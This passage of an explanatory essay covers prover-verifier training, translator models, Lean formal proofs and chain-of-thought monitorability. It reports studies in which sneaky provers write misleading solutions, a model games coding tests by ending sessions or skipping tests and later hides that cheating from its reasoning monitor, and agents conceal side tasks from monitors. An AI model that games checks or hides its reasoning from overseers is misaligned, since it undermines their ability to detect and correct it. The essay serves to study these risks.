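The results depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had taken a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation to train, the prover wrote repetitive nonsense, such as repeated promises to introduce useful concepts. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Training went similarly across verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size. A developer who wants a stand-in for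 human readers therefore can't just pick the most capable model available.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot over the rounds. An early solution that convinced the verifier answered a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one looked like an ordinary calculation but assumed that November had 11 days.

People also seemed to catch fewer mistakes in the later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with a flawed design. Ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy. The main study mixed the rounds at random but left out the sneaky solutions. The evidence is therefore fairly good that training with a verifier makes honest solutions easier for people to judge, but much weaker on how well people resist solutions meant to mislead them.

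### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee report that the version trained for correctness alone got about 80% of the problems right and the version trained with the verifier got about 60%, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

This may overestimate the loss of accuracy, because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that it used to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues think that a model might lose little or no accuracy if it could first work freely and a second model then rewrote its working as an explanation.

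Using one model for both roles may also have reduced accuracy. The helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was learning to give wrong answers in its other role.

The accuracy gap also depends on which model the checkable one is compared with. Training for correctness alone made solutions steadily harder to read, so the researchers could have stopped that training early and compared against a less accurate but more readable model, which would have made the gap smaller. They did not do this because they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

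It is also unclear whether the tax would be similar on other problems, because the researchers used only one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. On harder problems, a clear solution might be much more difficult to write, or writing one might help the model avoid mistakes. The method also needs known answers, because both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on them. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write checkable solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows, but they did not test this.

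Because of the 45-second limit, the human results apply only to quick checks. Someone with ten minutes might be able to follow a solution that seems unintelligible at first.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried the separation that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They took a solver trained only for correct answers and left it unchanged while they trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions. A sneaky translator received the right answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

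Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require a complete prover to be right every time, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. Under their definition, a model that often makes mistakes can still give checkable solutions, as long as the verifier catches the mistakes.

They measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

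| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver, followed by the translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But this test was fairly easy, because the translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and told the translator to end with it. It is less clear whether the new explanations were easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no tests with people and report only that the explanations generally became shorter and better organised.

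The 22.3% baseline is weak. Kim and Lee sped up the older method with several changes, such as telling the sneaky prover the right answer, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. The single model also had to write its final solution straight away, whereas the solver and translator together produced two texts. They acknowledge that this lack of room to reason could have been a main cause of the low score. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from giving the two jobs to different models.

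The solver and translator were also small, old models, both versions of Llama 2, which was released in 2023. The smallest current models would solve most of these problems easily.

Research on voice assistants gives better evidence that separation protects accuracy. Written reasoning is tiresome to listen to, especially if it contains equations. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, compared several ways of getting answers that are easy to follow by ear. They obtained these results with Qwen2.5-7B, a model that does well on school mathematics:

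| How the system answered | School mathematics | University science |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 92.7% | 50.7% |
| Instructions to answer in a style suited to speech | 87.6% | 45.1% |
| Training to answer in that style | 68.7% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary reasoning, then a separate model that rewrote it | 93.2% | 47.4% |

Training the model to speak clearly lowered its score on school mathematics by 24 points, close to the drop in the OpenAI experiment. The trained model's answers averaged 45 words, compared with 154 for ordinary reasoning, so it had much less room to work things out. With a separate rewriter, the answers were just as short, but the system lost nothing on school mathematics and about 3 points on science. The rewriter had fewer than half as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the model that did the reasoning.

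With the separate rewriter, listeners waited about eight seconds for the system to start speaking if it finished reasoning first, or under three if the rewriter summarised the reasoning as it was produced.

Woo and colleagues also asked people to rate 60 spoken answers from each system. On school mathematics, the rewritten answers scored 4.4 out of 5 for conciseness, against 3.7 for ordinary reasoning, but scores for ease of understanding hardly differed. The researchers did not ask the listeners to find mistakes. A short answer that sounds natural may omit the step a listener would need to notice an error, so these ratings don't show that the answers were legible in Kirchner and colleagues' sense.

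### How much a rewritten solution reveals

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer, a much weaker requirement than reflecting how the solver reached that answer. The translator was instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but training rewarded it only for keeping the answer and for the verifier's score.

In one of their examples, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version gave 42 and 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and answered 126. A reader has to do the missing sum to tell which answer is right. The example shows that a translation can omit a step the solver wrote down, though not how often this happens.

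The translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. Kim and Lee's reward did little to make it expose these errors, so only the verifier's skill protects the reader from them. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost 2 points for an explanation that was less convincing than average and at most about 1.7 for one that was more convincing.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the reasons. A valid argument that 42 and 126 make 168 is enough to establish the answer, however the solver found it. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the lender's model relied on a factor it should have ignored. A translator could write a plausible justification that never mentions that factor, much as the judges in Spamann's experiment left the defendant's character out of their written reasons. Translators are therefore better suited to questions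 whose answers people can check from the explanation alone.

Kirchner and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the model's original working alone. Training a model to make that working look good could limit its performance and might also teach it to hide its intentions. An overseer could still read the untouched working if it stayed readable, but keeping it readable is a separate problem for the developers of deployed models.

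### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a much stricter verifier than a small language model. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip many obvious steps, while a Lean proof must include them all. Human proofs also rely on centuries of published work, only a small part of which exists in Lean.

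In terms of the prover-verifier game, Lean's strength is soundness, because it checks proofs by fixed logical rules and doesn't need to be trained against sneaky provers. Completeness is harder to achieve, because Lean can't check a correct idea until someone has written out the full proof.

When people had to do that writing, it could take many years. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees studied a proof for four years and said they were only 99% certain it was right. Writing a formal proof then took about a decade.

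AI systems have made writing formal proofs far quicker. Mathematicians expected a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written one in 11 days.

PutnamBench gives a more detailed record of the change. It is a collection of problems from the Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates, translated into formal languages including Lean. In 2025 the contest's best score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2. When the benchmark was new, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, reported that existing AI methods had solved only one of its 640 Lean problems.

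Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) describes a proving program that had solved 637 of the 672 problems by December 2025. Logical Intelligence reported 668 two weeks later, and its *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the program had solved all 672 by August 2026.

| Date | Problems solved in Lean | Average cost per solved problem | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1 of 640 | – | – |
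| Previous record, December 2025 | 462 of 660 | – | – |
| 22 December 2025 | 637 of 672 | $54 | $377 |
| 6 January 2026 | 668 of 672 | $68 | $1,012 |
| 25 August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 | $1,469 |

The average cost rose because the company spent more on the remaining problems. It started with a limit of $100 per problem and raised it after each failure. The whole benchmark cost $49,714. If the averages in the table cover every problem solved up to each date, the last 35 problems cost roughly $440 each. A perfect score was therefore much more expensive per problem than 95%, though still cheap compared with years of expert labour.

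The average proof took about six hours and contained 924 lines of code. The program submitted code to Lean an average of about 2,500 times per proof, and 37,061 times for the most demanding problem.

A valid formal proof is still of little use if it proves the wrong statement, and Lean can't detect this because it has only the formal version. While working on the problems, Aleph found 28 whose Lean version did not match the original English. Staff at the company checked the corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. About 4% of the benchmark's formal statements were therefore faulty, even though its creators had already cross-checked the translations.

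### Accuracy bought with computation

Kung and colleagues measured how much difference repeated attempts make, using 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half basic and half advanced. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to write Lean proofs both on its own and with LEAP, a system that organises the work.

With LEAP, the model writes an argument in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to the checker's error messages. If this fails, the model divides the problem into smaller results, called lemmas. Once Lean confirms that the lemmas would together prove the theorem, the model tackles each one in the same way. LEAP stores the lemmas so that the model can reuse them.

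| Task | Basic problems | Advanced problems |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in ordinary language, one attempt (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Lean proof, average of 128 separate attempts | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Lean proof, at least one success in 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Lean proof with LEAP, two runs | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Requiring a formal proof greatly reduced success in a single attempt. An older version of Gemini scored 55.2% on the basic problems when it could write in ordinary language, but the newer one succeeded only 4.6% of the time in Lean. When the researchers gave the newer model a correct proof in ordinary language to translate, it succeeded at least once in 128 attempts on only 20.0% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones. Kung and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lay mainly in writing valid Lean rather than in the mathematics.

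With LEAP, the model did better in Lean than the older one had in ordinary language. But this doesn't rule out that formal proof lowers performance, because the older model had one attempt and LEAP had two long runs. A fair comparison would give the same model as much computation to write and revise proofs in ordinary language.

Some of LEAP's success came from Lean itself. Without dividing problems into lemmas, the model solved 36.6% of the basic problems when it could revise a single attempt up to 20 times using Lean's error messages, nearly twice its success rate with 128 separate attempts. A strict checker can thus make a model more accurate by showing it where a proof fails, but it can't show whether a plan is worth pursuing. On one Putnam problem, the model failed in eight runs when the researchers removed a step in which a language model reviewed each proposed set of lemmas. In one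 of those runs, it kept proposing as a lemma the statement it was trying to prove.

Requiring solutions that can be checked reduced accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. With Lean, developers can avoid most of that loss by using more computation, since a failed attempt wastes only computation. This works only because it is so hard to get Lean to accept a wrong proof. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover for its verifier's score alone, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20%, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. More computation makes that problem worse, because it gives the prover more chances to find the verifier's weaknesses.

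Producing checkable proofs is also getting faster. LEAP proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam Competition in a total of 822 minutes. Two other systems that solved the full set had reported 2,682 and 3,889 minutes. The three systems used different models and settings, so these times are weak evidence of which method is best.

Computation has not removed the performance loss in every subject. LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory but only 2 of the 14 in geometry, which is notoriously hard to formalise in Lean without special tools.

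### What the checking found

In October 2026 the company Axiom formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest proofs in mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

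The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 as important departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a flaw in a published argument for it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and say they used a different route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

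The classification therefore still holds. The check changed no conclusions for mathematicians who had relied on it, but they now know that the flaw can't invalidate their own results. They could not have been sure of this beforehand, since almost nobody could have read the whole proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a general problem in mathematics. No researcher can check everything a new result depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can also rely on work by authors they don't know.

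Such checks matter more now that AI systems produce mathematics faster than people can read it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code had to be retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean is good at catching.

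Xena also warns against trusting the label "checked in Lean" without further checks. Lean has had a soundness bug, and readers need to run some tests on AI-written code before they rely on it. They also need to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians had in mind. This is far less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

A formal proof is not necessarily readable. Axiom's agents wrote nearly 2,900 lines of code for each page of the original, and Scientific American reports that another company's system turned a single paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines. Lean can check every step of these proofs, but few people will learn from them why a theorem is true. Axiom's mathematicians deal with this by publishing each formal proof with an explanation for human readers, according to Axios' *AI math startup's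 proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This resembles Kim and Lee's translator, except that readers don't have to judge from the explanation whether the result is correct, because Lean has already checked the proof.

Lean can also check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, whereas prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers. But a theorem has an exact statement and fixed rules of inference, and few decisions outside mathematics and computer programming have either. For example, no program can confirm that a nurse was right to worry about a patient. Kirchner and colleagues say that even their looser method, prover-verifier training, would struggle with face recognition.

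## What it costs to keep a model's reasoning readable

A separate translator can explain a model's answers without changing how the model reasons. Developers also want to read the original reasoning, because it may show what the model is doing before the results do. A model working as an agent can edit files and run programs for hours without anyone watching each step, so developers use another language model, called a monitor, to read the agent's actions and chain of thought and flag anything suspicious.

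A polished explanation would be less useful to an overseer than a chain of thought, because a model writes an explanation to satisfy a reader and a chain of thought to reach an answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect the chain of thought to be informative. Training doesn't penalise anything the model writes there, and it favours whatever text helps the model get the answer right. An overseer can learn what they need to know from such text even if it is clumsy and full of abandoned ideas.

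Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from the available evidence. The written reasoning doesn't have to be complete for a monitor to do this. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

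### Leaving the reasoning alone

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced models while it was learning to program. The model had to change some code so that it passed a set of tests, and it found two ways to get the reward without doing the work. One was to end the session before all the tests had run, and the other was to make the program skip tests. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. It did much better when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions:

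| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caught ending the session early | 40% | 93% |
| Caught skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Caught overall | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that were one of these two cheats | 81% | 77% |

The last row understates both monitors' precision. They checked for cheating of any kind, but the row counts alarms about cheats other than the one being measured as mistakes.

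Because a model's reasoning can reveal plans to cheat, a developer might want to train the model not to have such thoughts. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model, on tasks it could pass by editing the tests, though it was told not to. When they rewarded it only for passing, it cheated more and more often, and its reasoning openly described the plan. They then based part of the reward on a monitor's rating of the reasoning. Early in training, this produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With further training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating.

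Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning text, even if the resulting model is slightly less capable or more expensive. They call this sacrifice a monitorability tax. The early improvement in their experiment is an example of what a developer would give up. In principle, a developer could train on the monitor's output for a while and stop before the reasoning became less revealing, but it is hard to tell when that happens.

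Developers have other reasons to shape a model's reasoning, and some are easier to resist than others. A company that shows the reasoning to its users will want it to follow the same content rules as the answers, but it can leave the reasoning alone and show users a summary written by a second model. Developers may also shorten the reasoning, which saves computation but gives the monitor less to read, and a summary doesn't solve that problem.

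The legibility tax comes from training a model to write checkable solutions, while the monitorability tax comes largely from not training its reasoning text at all.

### How researchers score monitorability

OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. They were of three kinds:

- The researchers changed something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer.
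- They set problems with only a few possible solutions and tested whether a monitor could tell which steps the model had taken.
- They checked a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated, and tested whether a monitor could predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If a model cheats in 2% of tasks, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0.

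In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. The results varied by subject, and models were very hard to monitor on one test of whether they were telling users what they wanted to hear.

Longer reasoning is useful only if it contains more of what the monitor needs, so the link with length doesn't mean that padding would help. A further experiment supports this distinction. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it about its own behaviour, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. Monitors learned more from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to this follow-up question than from the reply itself. This way of improving monitoring also takes little extra computation, because a developer needs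 to generate the additional text only when a case needs a closer look.

### Reinforcement learning and a correction

Reinforcement learning might make reasoning less informative even if nobody rewards or punishes the text directly. For example, a length limit can train a model to write less. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its largest training runs. Monitorability rose early on and then changed little, so the company concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale had not materially reduced it. This evidence comes from only two runs at one company, which warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

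One evaluation tested whether monitors could tell when a model was deliberately underperforming, and the score dropped late in training. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues traced the drop to how they had selected problems.

In evaluations of this kind, the model answers each problem 30 times with a change, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. If it gives the wrong answer suggested by the hint 12 times with the hint and 6 times without, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. The original analysis kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero. But if a hint has no real effect, about half of the estimates will be above zero by chance, and the monitor's score will drop for failing to find an influence that didn't exist.

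The new method uses 60% of the answers to select problems. A problem qualifies only if its effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error (a measure of how much the effect could vary by chance). The method calculates the score from the other 40%, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. After about 600 training steps, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, too few to report a score. The correction removed an apparent exception to the December finding, but it did not show that monitorability held up in those later steps, because there was hardly any deliberate underperformance left to detect. The December comparisons between models also used the old selection method, so their scores may contain some of the same noise.

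Newer models have changed the evidence more than the correction did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical document as describing a "substantial decrease". Astra scored lower than Sol at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the drop.

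OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore become less monitorable without behaving worse, though overseers are then less able to detect bad behavior.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The December study also measured how extra computation can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. A larger model does more calculation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A smaller model has to write more to solve the same problem, which gives a monitor more to read.

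To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models, using up to 100 times as much computation for some as for others in the initial training on text. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal capability. They measured capability by the average score on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and competitive programming.

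In general, a smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computation to produce an answer. The size of the tax depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with that computation. Suppose that a large model spends 10 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one spends 2 units per token and needs 10,000 tokens:

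| Choice | Tokens written | Computation used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 10,000 units | Original capability |
| Small model, high effort | 10,000 | 20,000 units | Same capability, easier to monitor |
| Large model, more effort | 2,000 | 20,000 units | Slightly more capable, harder to monitor than the small model |

These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern OpenAI found. To get more monitorability, a developer who was content with the large model at low effort uses more computation, twice as much in this example, but loses no capability. One who would have used the extra computation anyway loses a little capability. OpenAI describes this second trade as slightly reduced capability for far more monitorability.

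This is the closest thing here to a fair measurement of the tax, because the models were trained on the same reinforcement-learning tasks and the researchers compared them at equal capability. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI did not count waiting time either, and someone who wants an answer in seconds may not accept a model that has to write ten times as much, even if the computation is affordable.

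Training models directly for monitorability may be a cheaper way to keep their reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. No monitor judges the text, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and had some benefits for models they had not altered. The method would be cheaper overall only if the models remained as capable and the extra training cost less than running a smaller model for longer.

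### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

All these costs apply to a model that keeps reasoning in words. A model's internal state is a set of vectors, or long lists of numbers, and turning it into a word discards most of the detail. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more, though not all of it is necessarily useful.

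Current models write their reasoning down partly because of how they are built. A standard model processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can pass its results to higher layers, for the current token or later ones, but not to lower layers. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can hold must therefore restart at the bottom, and only a written token can carry its results there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues on this basis that long chains of reasoning must pass through the text. The paper also predicts that the most dangerous tasks will need long reasoning, so monitors may be most useful where the stakes are highest.

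Developers can loosen this limit by running the same layers several times before the model writes a token, a design called recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the design appeals commercially because it lets a smaller, cheaper model perform better. Hashim cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. A model that reasoned entirely in vectors would pass them from one step to the next and might write nothing until the answer.

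To measure how much performance is lost by reasoning in words, researchers would have to compare writing out tokens with looping through the model's layers, using equal computation. Suppose a model has 60 layers. Running them twice before writing one token takes about as much computation as running them once for each of two tokens, and either way a calculation can pass through 120 layers. Writing a token after the first pass means that only a word returns to the first layer, but it leaves a record that the model can use later. Looping keeps the full vector but leaves no such record halfway. If the looped model solves more problems, the difference is the performance lost by using words for that step.

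Such a test should also count the computation used in training. A developer can train a standard model on every token of a written solution at once, because the whole text is known in advance. If each step depends on a vector from the step before, the model has to calculate the steps in order, which is slower. Models can also learn from the vast amount of reasoning people have already written, all of it in words. Once the comparison includes training, reasoning in words could therefore have only a small disadvantage, or even an advantage.

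Astra's performance can't settle the question because OpenAI also changed the training data and the grading of its reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the design. The experiments in which written reasoning lowered accuracy on face and grammar tasks don't settle it either, because they compared reasoning in words with answering immediately, not with an equal amount of reasoning in vectors.

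### Better models need to write less

Keeping the standard design would not be enough to preserve monitorability, because ordinary improvements also let models do more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and the question length at which models reach that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. According to MATS, a research fellowship programme, the study forecasts more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports on UK AI Security Institute tests that used a separate set of mathematics problems. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve some problems without written working that take a strong competition student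 about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without writing out their steps if their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that predicting text well correlates strongly with reasoning without writing out the steps.

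This could raise the monitorability tax over time. New models are more capable largely because they predict text better, so a developer who wanted a model that still needed to write out its reasoning might have to give up some of that improvement or run a smaller model for longer. However, the tests of unwritten reasoning only measure how much a model could leave out. In normal use, it may still write down reasoning that it could do without writing.

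### Evidence from a few companies

Most of this evidence comes from a few companies, mainly OpenAI. Testing a released model can establish that its reasoning is informative on particular tasks, or that it scores lower than an earlier model. It can also show that a highly capable model is still fairly easy to monitor, which is enough to refute a claim that no model can be both.

Models from different companies are harder to compare, because outsiders don't always see the same form of reasoning. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured how often monitors caught agents doing a side task that the agents were supposed to hide. Access to the reasoning raised that rate by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, METR could read GPT-5's original reasoning but only a summary of Claude's.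 Monitors also caught Claude very often from its actions alone, which left less room for improvement. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-5's reasoning was more candid.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models from more than one company before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The decline is therefore less likely to be specific to OpenAI's own tests. But successive models differ in size, data, design and training, so a trend across them can't show which change caused the decline or how much performance a company would have lost by avoiding that change.

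A company's decision to release a model with less readable reasoning is weak evidence that readability would have made the model much less capable or efficient. The company may have gained a lot of capability or saved only a little computation, and a competitor's launch might have made even a small gain seem worthwhile. To measure the difference, the company would have to train a second version that differed only in the feature that made the reasoning harder to read, and few companies would pay to train a full-sized model they did not intend to sell.

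## Whether the costs are worth paying

Whether requiring reasons is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how many more errors it helps reviewers catch and how much harm each unnoticed error does.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1. An error that a reviewer catches is worth 0, because nobody acts on it, and an uncaught error costs *L*. If *L* is 3, an uncaught error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The comparison might then look like this:

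| | Without reasons | With legible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 60% |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | One-fifth | Four-fifths |
| Uncaught errors, as a share of all answers | 16% | 8% |
| Average value of an answer | 0.8 − 0.16*L* | 0.6 − 0.08*L* |

For every 100 answers, the requirement results in 20 fewer right answers and 8 fewer uncaught errors. It is therefore worthwhile when *L* exceeds 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5. In general, the break-even value of *L* is the reduction in right answers divided by the reduction in uncaught errors.

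The accuracy figures are close to those for the two versions of OpenAI's prover, but the catch rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The decision-maker makes twice as many errors when giving reasons, so requiring reasons has no benefit unless reviewers catch more than 60% of those errors. *L* has to exceed 5 if they catch 70%, but only about 1.7 if they catch 90%.

When the stakes are very high, legible reasons are not enough. Throwing every answer away is worth 0, and once *L* passes 7.5, even the answers with reasons are worth less than that. It would then be better to find a more accurate decision-maker or a better reviewer. In this example, requiring reasons is the best choice only when *L* is between 2.5 and 7.5, and several complications can move or remove that range:

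| Complication | Values of *L* for which requiring reasons is best |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| Reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of right answers, with or without reasons | 2.25 to 6.75 |
| They do so only when there are no reasons to read | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| They do so only when there are reasons to read | 3.25 to 6.75 |
| Writing and reading the reasons costs 0.04 per answer | 3 to 7 |
| One error in eight comes with a false explanation that fools every reviewer | None |
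| One error in four does | None |

False explanations do the most damage. If they accompany one error in eight, explained answers are better than unexplained ones only when *L* is above 5, where both do more harm than good. If they accompany one error in four, giving reasons no longer reduces the number of uncaught errors.

Requiring reasons looks better if reviewers can correct the errors they catch. If correcting them took no time or other resources, 92% of answers would end up right with reasons and 84% without, so the requirement would be worthwhile whatever the value of *L*. Where the requirement itself improves decisions, as it seems to have done when doctors had to justify prescribing antibiotics, the main drawback left to weigh is the time it takes. An organisation could estimate its own catch rates by adding known errors to the work its reviewers check, though planted errors may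 be easier to spot than real ones.

### Experts who answer to outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, gives a reason to expect a large loss of performance when experts must justify themselves to the public. The argument has four steps:

1. Public oversight requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
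3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The second step matters most, and it covers two kinds of reason. Some are fully explicit but take training to assess, such as a statistician's grounds for distrusting a result. Others are tacit, such as a paediatrician's sense from a glance that a baby needs urgent attention.

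Nguyen builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 lectures. O'Neill thought that experts required to give legible reasons would invent some for the public without changing their decisions. Nguyen thinks the decisions may change too, and uses arts funding as an example. In the early years of the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency, critics in Congress complained that the plays it funded had sold few tickets. Officials who have to show good sales could rule out plays that are unlikely to sell and choose among the rest on merit. But they could also come to choose whichever plays will sell best, and stop using their knowledge of theatre. As Nguyen points out, the public needs experts because they understand things the public does not, so limiting them to what the public understands defeats the purpose.

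In terms of the break-even rule, inventing reasons leaves accuracy at 80% but makes errors harder to catch. Accuracy falls if experts make only the decisions they can defend.

One reply is that most of Nguyen's cases involve targets instead of explanations. For example, the US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have had fewer traffickers to convict and so would have appeared to be failing. A written explanation could have corrected that impression. Nguyen chose such cases because they are the starkest examples of intrusive oversight, so they are a poor guide to the harm done by asking experts to explain themselves in their own words.

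Experts can also explain themselves to other experts. The doctors who had to justify antibiotics wrote for colleagues, who could follow a clinical argument. Nguyen agrees that expert reviewers do less harm but points out that the public must then trust the reviewers, who may side with the people they review. Regulators, for instance, may hope for a well-paid job in the industry they regulate. Even expert reviewers may misunderstand a group whose members rely on years of shared experience. Neither problem arises when Lean checks a mathematical proof.

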